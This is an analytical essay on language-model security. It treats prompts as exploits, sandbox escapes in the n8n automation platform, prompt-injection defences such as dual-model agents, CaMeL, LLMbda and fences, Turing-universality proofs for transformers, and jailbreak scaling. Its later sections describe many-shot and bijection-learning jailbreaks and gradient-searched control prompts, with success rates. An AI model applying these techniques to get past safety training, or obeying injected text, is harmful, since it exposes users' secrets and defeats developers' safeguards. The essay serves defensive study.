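The game also covers attacks that work only sometimes. A prompt that extracts the number in 2% of conversations gives an attacker with one guess about 86 million times the chance of success that the game permits. One leak in a million conversations would still exceed the limit more than 4,000 times over. A developer might reasonably accept a looser limit than blind guessing, but once the limit is fixed, whether an attack exceeds it is a factual question.

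So the most useful part of the term "exploit" still applies to language models, because an assistant can have a security property and a prompt can violate it. Whether the prompt is also a program for a weird machine depends on whether the assistant has weird states.

### What happens to the weird state

Anyone who inspected the password server's memory could have seen the broken link before a secret leaked, but inspecting the assistant's context would reveal no such fault. Just before the leak, the context contains the developer's instruction, the secret and the attacker's message. The intended assistant would have exactly the same context after receiving that message, but would refuse to reveal the secret.

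Calling the real assistant's state weird can't help to explain or predict the leak that follows, because the leak is the only reason for the label. The state can be classed as weird by eliminating Dullien's other categories, since the assistant is partway through a step that will end wrongly and its state is therefore neither sane nor transitory.

The role probes are the most promising alternative. Ye and colleagues describe prompt injection as "state poisoning", and suggest that a mismatch between a text's tag and its score on the probes might reveal an attack before the model replies. The mismatch would then be a fault in the model's internal state that someone could detect in advance, as on the server. But unlike a broken link, the mismatch is a matter of degree, and even the least convincing forgeries sometimes worked. It also occurs without an attack. The harmless gardening conversation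 showed a severe mismatch when all of it was in user tags. And a user who persuades the assistant to reveal its secret, but doesn't imitate another role, might produce no mismatch at all.

Dullien proved the array server safe by listing every case. Without an independent way to recognise weird states, a defender can't do the same for an assistant. Nobody can list every context in which an assistant might reveal its number, and testing is a poor substitute. To be 95% confident that an assistant leaks in fewer than 1 in 4.3 billion conversations, a developer would have to watch it keep the secret in about 13 billion randomly chosen conversations. The result would apply only to conversations of the kind sampled, and attackers choose theirs deliberately.

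## The view that the danger lies in the software around the model

If nobody can list every context in which an assistant might misbehave, a defender can try to limit the damage. A model only produces text, and ordinary software has to act on that text before it can send an email or delete a file. On this view, it matters little whether a hostile prompt is a program, a lucky input or an instruction the model followed as designed, because the damage happens in the software that acts on the output without checking it.

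The view doesn't cover every attack. If a jailbreak makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the text itself is the harm. The view applies mainly to prompt injection and to agents that can take actions.

### Parsers and tools

Von Hippel and Miyazono's *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* locates the danger in two features of current products, structured output and tool use. In structured output, a developer asks the model for data in a fixed format so that a program can read it. In tool use, the model writes a specially formatted command, and software on the developer's server carries it out and returns the result.

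Software needs a parser to read a model's structured output. According to von Hippel and Miyazono, developers extend these parsers piecemeal as customers ask for features, and usually run them alongside the main application with no isolation. An attacker who can steer the model could make it write malformed data that exploits a bug in the parser. They imagine a company that lets users submit descriptions of start-up pictures for computers, has a model draw the most popular ones, and sends the pictures to every customer. An attacker might get the model to draw a picture that exploits the image parser on those computers. The attack would resemble FORCEDENTRY, except that a model would produce the malicious file.

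Tools expose software that attackers already know how to exploit. The only extra step is getting the model to issue the right commands. In one published type of attack, an injected prompt makes the model write a harmful database command, which the software runs as written. A safer design would accept only commands from a small, predefined part of the database language.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence of how often such attacks happen. Maitai, a company that routes requests to models, told von Hippel and Miyazono that about 21.2% of its customers' requests involved structured output and 32.7% involved tool calls. These figures measure how much one firm's customers use the features, not whether the features are insecure. Von Hippel and Miyazono also ran a survey, which they call anecdotal, of five founders backed by Y Combinator, a startup investor that had also backed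 von Hippel's company. Four used structured output but only one had written a custom parser, which doesn't fit well with the idea that developers improvise their parsers.

Von Hippel and Miyazono's proposed remedies include stricter checks on the format of output. One existing technique lets a model write only text in a chosen formal language. This protects the parser, but it can't distinguish a user's request to forward an email from a stranger's, because both requests produce the same valid command. They also want software to enforce policies on tools, such as never letting a database tool delete data. Such policies would help, though they have more to do with permissions than with parsing.

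### A sandbox with gaps

*Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) provides a much more detailed case. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, a security vendor with a commercial interest in such problems being widespread, but the company whose product they attacked confirmed and patched the flaws.

The product, n8n, lets businesses connect forms, databases, email and AI models into automated workflows, and it stores the passwords and keys for everything it connects. Users can put short pieces of JavaScript, called expressions, into a workflow's settings, for example to insert a customer's name into a message. A sandbox is supposed to keep these expressions away from the rest of the n8n process, which can decrypt the stored keys.

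The sandbox turns an expression into a tree, in which each node represents a piece of syntax such as a function call or an addition. When it finds a name, it checks the type of the node above and rewrites the name so that it can refer only to data the workflow may use. However, it had instructions for only 25 of the 72 node types in the standard description of JavaScript syntax. It left names under the other 47 types unchanged, so they could refer to the real n8n process.

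Cohen and Fogel reported a sandbox escape on 21 December 2025. The n8n team patched it in two days, and the pair found another the next day. In January n8n released nine security fixes. In February Cohen and Fogel bypassed all nine with a single expression that used one of the 47 missing types. They describe the fixes as checks on an expression while it runs, but the dangerous name had already got through when the expression was rewritten.

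The compiler didn't warn the programmers that their list of 25 was incomplete, because the type definitions they used also left out that piece of syntax. Once the name had passed through unchanged, the software was in something close to what Dullien calls a weird state.

Anyone who could reach a public form could exploit another flaw without an account. Suppose a form's second page thanks visitors by name. n8n processed that page in two passes. It first inserted whatever the visitor had typed, treating it as plain text, and then searched the finished page for expressions and evaluated any it found. A visitor who typed an expression instead of a name could get n8n to run it.

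Each pass worked correctly on its own, but the second was safe only if the workflow's designer had written every expression on the page, and the first pass made that assumption false. Combined with a sandbox escape, the flaw let a stranger run any code on the server. Cohen and Fogel showed that someone with this access could decrypt the stored keys and secretly route a company's requests to its AI provider through another server. Filters on the model's prompts and answers would not detect any of this.

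The attack involved no language model, although Cohen and Fogel used one to help find the February escape. The case is good evidence that the software around a model can fail by itself, but it provides no evidence about how such software behaves when a model is one of its parts, a question they leave open.

### Three additions to the weird machine

Cohen and Fogel say that orchestration platforms such as n8n require three extensions to the idea of a weird machine. The first is that the attacker's instruction set can grow. Each revision of JavaScript may add syntax that an old sandbox doesn't recognise, so the defender can fall behind without changing anything. They contrast this with older weird machines, whose instructions they regard as fixed. This overstates the difference, because an ordinary software update can also change which gadgets a program contains. But a programming language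 almost always grows, which favours the attacker.

Their next extension is composition, where two processing stages that are each sound form a weird machine that neither contains alone. Their example is the form. The idea isn't entirely new, since they compare it to return-oriented programming, but it is a useful warning to anyone who audits one stage at a time.

The remaining extension, called trust laundering, explains why composition is dangerous. Data from a stranger enters a workflow as untrusted input. After one step it counts as workflow data, after another as a finished message, and finally it controls an action that uses the company's credentials. Each step treats its input as being as trustworthy as the step itself, so the data comes to be trusted without anyone deciding to trust it.

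This is the most useful of the three for thinking about agents, because a model can easily make untrusted input look trustworthy. For example, when an assistant summarizes a stranger's email, the summary is in the assistant's own words and doesn't show which parts the stranger influenced.

### Whether such a sandbox can be fixed

Cohen and Fogel call the practice of listing and blocking dangerous syntax "unfixable", and cite their repeated escapes from n8n's sandbox as proof. They point out that Oracle deprecated a similar security system in Java after years of escapes and patches, and that vm2, a popular JavaScript sandbox, was abandoned in 2023, revived, and broken again in 2026. Other teams also escaped from n8n's sandbox during the same few months. This history makes another escape likely, but can't prove that every future version will fail.

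Their way of measuring the problem is also unreliable. They describe the 47 missing types as the weird machine's instruction set, yet they put 31 of these in the lowest risk category. The escape of 24 December used a function call, one of the 25 types the rewriter did handle. They also report in one place that they tested every missing type and in another that 46 remain untested.

Cohen and Fogel propose fixing this with an allowlist that accepts only the syntax workflows need. If n8n had rejected any syntax the rewriter had no instructions for, the February escape would have failed, and n8n would block new syntax by default. The 24 December escape might well have worked anyway, since most useful allowlists would include function calls. Cohen and Fogel concede that attackers may find dangerous combinations of permitted syntax, and their table of broken sandboxes includes one that used an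 allowlist.

So an allowlist deals with the growth of the language, but not with the power of whatever it permits. Cohen and Fogel therefore regard isolation as the minimum, meaning that expressions should run in a separate process that can't reach the keys. The automation company Zapier already used this kind of isolation. A researcher found a flaw there in 2022, but it came from letting everyone on an account share one environment, and the isolation itself held. The form was easier to repair. n8n removed its second pass, which turned out to be unnecessary, and the form kept all its features.

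An allowlist can give a guarantee when it permits very little. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a language for messages between software agents, built from eight basic verbs such as "tell" and "ask". Agents can teach each other new kinds of message, but the definitions can't be recursive, exceed fixed size limits or redefine the basic verbs. O'Connor used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the language stays *deterministic context-free* however many definitions agents add. Messages in such a language can be nested, but each has only one correct reading, and it is possible to decide whether two parsers agree.

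O'Connor concludes that the parser contains no weird machine. The claim covers only the parser and the part that expands new definitions, not the tools or what an agent does with a message. A valid "tell" message can contain any sentence in quotation marks, including an injected instruction. If a language model reads that instruction, the safe grammar around it won't protect the model.

### If the attacker controls the model

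A more cautious approach is to assume that the attacker can make the model write anything, and ask what the rest of the system can still guarantee. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can reliably meet this standard, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

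The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never processes untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose the user wants to send a report to an address somewhere in a long document. The privileged model prompts the quarantined one to find the address and store it under a label, then issues a command to send the report to the address under that label. Ordinary software fills in the address when it sends the email, so the privileged model never receives any text the attacker wrote.

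The code-then-execute pattern takes this further. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task, which may call tools and quarantined models. An attacker can no longer add steps to the task but may still corrupt the data that passes through them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that sends today's calendar to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't make the assistant write to anyone else, but it can change what the boss reads. In the report example, an injection could supply the wrong address.

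Attackers can do less if the quarantined model can give only very short answers. In another of the patterns, a separate model reads each file in a folder and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can do no more than make the model mistake it for an invoice.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines code-then-execute with labels. Its interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and checks those labels against a policy before every tool call, so it could refuse to send money to an account number that came from a stranger's email.

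Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two ways for secrets to leak from CaMeL without their labels. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret if that change happens. When the balance is high, the flag stays public, and the program can use it to decide whether to email a stranger. The second leak comes from a loop that reruns a program after it fails, which is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so an attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time through repeated attempts.

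Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda to rule out such mistakes by proof. It is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of a program passes the labels on. The conversation with the model also has a label, so once an untrusted web page enters it, everything the model writes there counts as untrusted, including any code. A program can also start a temporary copy of a conversation or clear one, so a developer can build the dual-model pattern or a different design in LLMbda.

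The guarantee is a form of *noninterference*, which means that what an observer can see doesn't depend on data the observer isn't allowed to see. Suppose two runs start out identical except for a secret bank balance. Let μ(q) be the probability that the observer sees result q in one run, and ν(q) the probability in the other. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop when a check fails. Garby and colleagues prove that there is always a third set of probabilities, ω, for which

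μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

If both runs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, so ω can't be larger than either. All three are then equal, and the observer learns nothing about the balance. Otherwise, μ and ν differ by at most the average chance of not finishing. If 2% of runs stop early whatever the balance, the probability of any result can differ by at most two percentage points.

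The theorem holds for every program in the language, including any code the model writes during a run. It assumes that the developer labelled the data correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. It also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, although real websites and banks are outside it.

Many useful tasks require breaking the strict rule. An agent can't pay a bill from a file, for example, without acting on untrusted data. LLMbda therefore lets a program *endorse* a value, or declare it trusted. If a quarantined model sorts an email into one of eight categories and the program endorses the answer, the attacker controls at most three bits. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't expose secrets, however carelessly a program uses it. But it can let through the kind of instruction the labels were meant to stop.

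They tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. The agent tries out its program in a simulated account until it works, and only then gets real data, so it doesn't need CaMeL's risky loop. The table shows the results for MiMo-v2.5, one of the three models they used.

| System | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks resisted |
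|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent without endorsement | 26 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL with policy checks off | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

The CaMeL figures for attacks cover only the runs that finished. The table supports the claim that LLMbda reduces usefulness less than CaMeL's own policies do, though with only 16 different tasks the margins of error are wide. It is much weaker evidence about security, because CaMeL resisted nearly every attack even with its checks off. In about two-thirds of the task and attack pairings, the agent's program would never call the tool the attacker needed, so the proof is a better reason than the benchmark to trust LLMbda.

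Across all three models, two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Labels can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one when the user has asked the agent to pay whichever bill the file contains.

### An agent that never obeys strangers

Noninterference also rules out some things that users want. Suppose Alice lets her assistant share her free times with anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger can then learn something about her calendar, as she intended. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a standard that allows this. Its framework, PlanTERS, compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner wrote before reading anything untrusted, and both need permission from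 the same monitor for every tool call. The only difference is that the reference agent never obeys instructions in untrusted text.

The real agent is *relatively secure* if injections don't let an attacker tell apart any secrets that the attacker couldn't also tell apart by interacting with the reference agent. An injected instruction that makes Alice's assistant send her calendar is acceptable, because an honest meeting request would have had the same effect. If the assistant also sends a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent would never send one.

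Dongol's main result proves that a *fence* makes any plan relatively secure. With a fence, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. In the proof, the real agent and the reference agent run side by side. Whenever an injection makes the real agent attempt an extra call, the monitor silently refuses it while the reference agent waits. All their other steps match, so an attacker sees the same messages in the same order from both.

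The fence has to go up early, because if it goes up after the agent has read an email but before it looks up a secret, an injection can still send out whatever the agent already had in memory. Asking the user for approval also leaves gaps. If Alice approves only the use of the email tool, an injected message can go out in place of her reply. If she approves the exact reply, only that text can go out, but an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether some private data is identical to it.

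The attacker in this proof has only partial control of the model. Each injection can make only one call. The call may include any secret the agent has, but a secret can't affect when the model follows the injection. The attacker sees the content of messages and the order in which they arrive, but not when they were sent or which calls the monitor refused. The theory doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the agent's request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, or agents whose model chooses each step as it goes. It also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything. LLMbda's labels can block such an injection.

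Even for leaks, the basic definition permits too much. Dongol describes an agent that reads a guess from a stranger and replies whether it matches a secret. An injection then makes the agent send the secret itself. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have distinguished them without the injection. But in a guessing game with a 32-bit secret, the injection raises the attacker's chance of naming the secret from about 1 in 2 billion to certainty. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter, *uniform* version, which this agent fails and the fence satisfies.

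No version measures usefulness. A monitor that refuses every call is perfectly secure by Dongol's standard, and an assistant can't reply to an email after reading it if the fence has removed its email tool.

### A flat array for agents

Dongol's proof works much like Dullien's proof for the array version of the password server, with the reference agent imitating the one that obeys strangers. The designs are also alike, because the array had no links for an attacker to redirect, and an injection into a code-then-execute agent can change the text of an email but not which tool the program calls next, unless that choice depends on untrusted text.

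Proofs about confinement also remove the need to recognise weird states inside a model. Garby and colleagues let the model write anything, and they prove a property of the program that handles its output. Dongol does the same within narrower limits. A defender who accepts these proofs does not need to decide whether a prompt is a program.

However, a confined agent usually does less than an unconfined one, whereas the array server did everything the linked-list server did, only more slowly. Each task the agent regains through endorsement gives an attacker another opening. Someone also has to decide for each agent which data to trust and which actions are dangerous.

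Garby and colleagues assume, as Dullien and Dongol do, that the attacker can't change the program itself, which for an agent means the software that runs it and checks its calls. Garby and colleagues proved that their interpreter follows the rules of their language, and Dongol lists what a real system would have to guarantee. Many companies will run their agents on platforms more like n8n, where the interpreter failed.

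## How much a prompt can make a model compute

Anyone who escaped from n8n's sandbox could run any JavaScript. An attacker who controls only a prompt has no such language and can make the model compute only by having it continue text. Whether a language model is an unusually general weird machine depends partly on how much it can compute this way.

In principle, a prompt can make a model perform any computation. Researchers have proved this for a transformer they designed themselves and for several existing models. The proofs are less useful to an attacker than they sound, because an attacker rarely needs more computing power.

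### Universal machines

Alan Turing described computation using an imaginary machine with a long tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies what to write in the cell, which way to move the head and which state to enter next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, some machine of this kind can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

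Some Turing machines are *universal*. If the tape contains a description of another machine, a universal machine will do whatever that machine would do. Anything that can imitate a universal machine is therefore universal too, or Turing-complete. Some universal machines are very small, which makes them easier to imitate. One of them, U15,2, has 15 states and two symbols, so its table has only 30 entries.

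### A transformer built to read programs

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which the representation of each token draws on those of the tokens before it. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, prove that there is a single transformer Γ, of fixed size, that can compute anything computable if it gets the right prompt. For every computable function φ there is a prompt π_φ such that

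readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

for every input x in the function's domain. Γ receives the prompt followed by the encoded input and writes tokens until it stops, and readout extracts the answer from what it wrote.

The same Γ has to work for every function, and each function's prompt has to work for every input, however long. There are infinitely many functions and inputs, so Γ can't store all the functions and a prompt can't list all the answers. The encoding and readout take time proportional only to the length of the input and the answer, which is too little time to compute many of the functions.

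The construction has three parts:

1. The programmer writes the function as a program for a simple machine with two tapes. Each instruction moves a head, writes a 0 or a 1, jumps to another instruction depending on the symbol under a head, or halts.
2. The prompt lists these instructions in a vocabulary of 23 tokens. A jump can be any length, so the prompt spells out the distance with a row of plus or minus signs.
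3. Γ runs the program by writing down what it does at each step. This record is its only memory, and it works out the current state of the tapes from the earlier entries.

The input is also given as a record of imaginary steps, which write it onto the tape and then jump back to the first instruction. Γ processes these steps as if it had generated them, much as the chatbots in Thomas's test processed a made-up conversation as if it had taken place.

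The method is also fairly efficient, since a computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes Γ at most on the order of t log t tokens. Γ must still write the steps out. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a transformer that answers at once can't even tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

But Qiu and colleagues chose Γ's weights by hand instead of training it. They assumed that its arithmetic is exact, that its attention goes only to the best-matching tokens, and that it always outputs the most likely token. The precision it needs also grows slowly with the length of the computation. The theorem shows that the transformer design allows a prompt to be a program in the full sense. It gives no reason to think that training on human text produces a transformer like Γ, which accepts only its own 23 tokens and is really a processor built from transformer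 parts.

### Trained models as universal machines

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) gave the first result for an existing model. A model that reads a limited amount of text and makes no random choices is only a finite-state machine, so Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory. The memory served as the tape and the model as the processor. A short program fetched a prompt from memory, sent it to the model, looked for instructions in the reply, updated the memory and began again.

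Each prompt represented one state of U15,2 and the symbol under its head. The model had to reply with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried them all at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most likely token, and every reply was correct. The prompts cover every step U15,2 can take, so this completed the proof.

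Schuurmans reports that the behaviour was brittle and that some other models failed. He could not get the model to handle "if-then-else" reliably, so he wrote every prompt with a plain "if-then".

The program around the model also did some of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, regarded this as a weakness and removed the external memory. In their version, the text itself is the memory. The model reads two symbols at the front of a long string and adds one or two symbols to the end, and then the reading window moves forward one symbol. Such a system is called a *Lag system*, which logicians have known to be universal since 1963.

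They translated U15,2 into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each giving the output for one pair of symbols. They then found a system prompt that made Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply every rule correctly, again at temperature zero and with all random seeds fixed. The prompt contained copies of the rules, so the model mostly had to look up the right one.

This method starts with the oldest text and works forward, whereas chatbot software normally gives the model the most recent text when a conversation gets too long. The method also needs software that moves the window and lets the model add two symbols when the string has to grow. The researchers controlled that software, but a chatbot user doesn't.

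Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, repeated the test on Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct with a smaller set of 1,857 rules. They found the system prompt by automated trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong to guide each new attempt. With the final prompt, the model produced the right output for every rule at temperature zero. Other researchers can run the same check because Meta has released the model's weights.

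Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with untrained networks. An English prompt wouldn't work on a network with random weights, so they instead trained a codebook that translates each symbol into a form the network happens to process correctly, then translates the result back. They never changed the network itself. This worked for each type of network they tried, once the network was above a certain size.

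They conclude that training makes a model more *programmable*, meaning that people can more easily find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want, but that it doesn't make the model universal. This is convincing, and it makes universality much less interesting. Schuurmans and colleagues had already shown that, with their method of decoding, even a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine. A 4-gram model is a table that predicts each word from the three before it, and it is far too crude to hold a conversation. If "general" means universal, large language models are no more general than that table, but they are easier for people to program.

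### Finite context and small errors

Strict universality also requires unlimited memory, which no product has. Γ writes at least one token for each step of its program, so a context window of a million tokens would hold fewer than a million steps. An ordinary processor running a billion instructions a second would finish them in about a thousandth of a second. The length of the file set a similar limit on the computer NSO built inside the image decoder.

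The Lag system can keep going for longer but is extraordinarily slow. If the string has n symbols, moving the simulated head one cell to the left takes 2n calls to the model, while moving it one cell to the right takes

n(n − 1)² + 3n

calls. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to go left and 980,400 to go right.

Errors are also more likely in a longer computation. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of getting all n steps right is then p^n.

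| Reliability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | About 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore run about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Even at 99.99% accuracy, a model's chance of moving the Lag system's head one cell to the right on a string of 100 symbols would be less than 1 in 10^42.

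The universality proofs avoid this problem by checking every case. The model's input is always the system prompt and one pair of symbols, and the researchers tested every pair that has a rule. With all randomness removed, the same input always gives the same output. An attacker who tries to run a long program inside an ordinary conversation can't check every case. Each step adds to the context, so no input repeats, and many products choose tokens partly at random.

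The table is only arithmetic, and real models could do better or worse. A model that writes out its reasoning may correct a mistake, but an uncorrected mistake stays in the context and can cause others. If the model performed each step three times and software took the majority answer, 99.9% reliability per step would become about 99.9997%, and 1,000 steps would succeed 99.7% of the time. However, this requires independent errors, and a model at temperature zero would make the same mistake three times.

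### Handing the work to an interpreter

Agents that can write and run code avoid most of these limits. An agent can add up a billion numbers by writing a loop of a few lines and running it in an interpreter, which almost never gets a step wrong, instead of doing the additions in text.

Reliability then depends mainly on how much the model has to write, however long the program runs. If a program is 200 tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability 99.99%, the whole program is right about 98% of the time. If the program crashes, the agent can read the error message and try again. Files and databases can also store far more than a context window.

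In Schuurmans's 2023 system, the model was the processor and ordinary software supplied the memory. When a model uses a code interpreter, software supplies both and the model only writes the program, so the combination is universal because the interpreter is.

An attacker who can inject text into such an agent can run any computation that fits within the sandbox's time and memory limits. The danger depends on what the code can access. An interpreter that can only do arithmetic on the numbers it receives can do little harm, while one that shares a process with a company's stored keys poses the same kind of risk as n8n's expressions.

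### Computing power and reachable outputs

Attackers already have computers, so they attack a model to get something their own machines don't have, such as dangerous knowledge stored in its weights, a secret in its system prompt or access to someone's email account. A proof of universality doesn't show that they can get any of these.

Lewandowski and colleagues write that universality "ensures the existence of a prompt for any computable behaviour", so that failure to get a behaviour is, in principle, a failure of prompting. Their proof supports this for computations on symbols that someone has put into the simulation. In the earlier example of the assistant with a secret number in its system prompt, an attacker might get the assistant to simulate any program, but that program would work on symbols the attacker supplied, which don't include the secret. To reveal the number, the assistant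 would have to break the developer's rule, which is a separate problem from simulating a program. In the proofs for trained models, the researchers wrote the system prompt themselves, so they had no developer's rules to overcome.

This fits Dullien's argument that an exploit depends on which states an attacker can reach, and that universality is neither necessary nor sufficient. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, has methods for working out which states can be reached, and two groups have applied them to prompts.

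*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) sampled requests to find out which outputs a user can reliably obtain. One test asked three small models for a story with a given level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and after each attempt told the model what it had been asked for and what it had produced. None of the models could cover the whole scale within five turns from at least 90% of starting points without examples, but two could when the prompt included five examples.

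Larger models were easier to control, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output. Models of this size are presumably universal too, since networks with random weights can be, but that evidently doesn't make them easy to steer.

The method also comes with a guarantee. Suppose a tester sorts outputs into N categories and wants to be sure, with confidence 1 − δ, of seeing every category that has a probability of at least p. It is enough to take

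m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples. With two categories, safe and unsafe, 368 samples without an unsafe output would give 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 1%. But as with testing whether the assistant keeps its secret, the result holds only for prompts drawn the way the tester drew them, so it doesn't rule out an attack found by deliberate search.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, deliberately searched for unusual prompts. They took a passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and looked for a short text that, placed before it, would make the model produce a chosen next token. A token is *reachable* with k tokens if some text of at most k tokens makes the model produce it. For all but the shortest texts, they used the gradient search that Zou and colleagues had developed for suffixes.

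A prompt of up to 10 tokens could make each of the three models tested produce the token that actually came next in the article more than 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens a model considered most likely, the figure was at least 85%. For tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary of one model, Falcon-7b, it was 46%. These are minimum figures, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

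Among the random target tokens that control text could elicit, unlikely ones needed hardly any more of it than likely ones. Adding four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Safety training works by making certain outputs unlikely, and if that is the only obstacle to producing them, a short text may be enough to remove it.

The experiment differs from a real attack in several ways. Bhargava and colleagues tested control over single tokens in encyclopedia text and didn't test refusals. Controlling a single token can matter, since Zou and colleagues' search targeted only the first few words of an answer, but an attacker usually needs the rest of the answer too. Bhargava and colleagues also put the control text before the fixed passage, whereas a chatbot's user writes after the developer's instructions. They mention putting it after the passage but didn't test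 that.

A defender would want proof that some outputs are unreachable whatever the attacker writes, as Dullien proved for the array version of his password server. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limited result of this kind for self-attention, the component of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. Take the output that the fixed text would produce by itself, and for each fixed token i let d_i be the size of the part at right angles to the target. No control text of k tokens can produce the target if, for any i,

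d_i > kγ_i.

The number γ_i depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and how large the numerical representations of the attacker's tokens can be. The fixed text shifts the output, and each token the attacker adds can cancel only a limited amount of that shift.

The theorem covers one self-attention layer, but a real model has many, with other components between them, so the theorem can't yet be used to certify any product. The bound also rises in proportion to k, the length of the attacker's text, so it excludes fewer outputs as that text gets longer, as Millière would expect. Current context windows allow attackers far more than the 10 tokens used in these experiments.

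## Whether better in-context learners are easier to attack

In-context learning usually improves with more examples. If attackers program a model through this ability, an attack made of examples should get stronger as it gets longer. It should also work best on the models that learn best from their prompts. Experiments support the first prediction, but the evidence on the second is mixed, partly because more capable models often have better defences.

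### The many-shot power law

During 2023 the largest context windows grew from the length of an essay to that of several novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use the extra room by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and putting a new request at the end. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently, on tasks ranging from insulting the user to giving instructions for weapons. In one test the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

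The improvement followed a formula. If P is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer after n examples, then, averaged over many requests,

−log P = C n^(−α) + K.

The left side falls as the attack gets stronger. C describes how well the model resists a single example, and the exponent α describes how quickly further examples reduce that resistance. K is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. C then determines the line's height at one example (its intercept), and α determines its steepness.

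The table shows the typical probability of a harmful answer from three imaginary models with K = 0.

| Examples | C = 10, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 10, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 4,096 | 86% | 73% | 29% |

Doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same result. Halving α is far more effective because it squares the number needed, so an attack that took 256 examples would take 65,536.

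Anil and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for them, both raised the intercept C without lowering the exponent α. The same happened when they trained models to resist the attack, using versions of it with up to ten examples. A higher intercept may be enough to protect a product with a short context window, but it only delays an attacker who has room for many more examples.

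In one test, a simpler defence, putting a warning before and after the attacker's text, cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues didn't measure how the warning affected ordinary use, but the result suggests that a developer may be able to block this attack without weakening in-context learning generally.

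"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also reports power laws on harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions, and presents them as some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. The shape of the curve is weak evidence, since Best-of-N also follows a power law without teaching the model anything. The effect of model size is stronger evidence. Larger Claude 2.0 models learned faster from examples on many tasks and also tended to need fewer examples before the attack succeeded.

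### A code learned in the prompt

Bijection learning depends even more directly on the model's ability to learn. The prompt teaches the model a randomly generated code, and the harmful request and the answer are both written in that code. Huang, Li and Tang (2025), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, could adjust the code's difficulty to suit the model. They tried several codes for each of 320 harmful requests and counted the attack as successful if any code worked. People checked the answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful.

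| Model | Requests that succeeded | Codes tried per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 36 |
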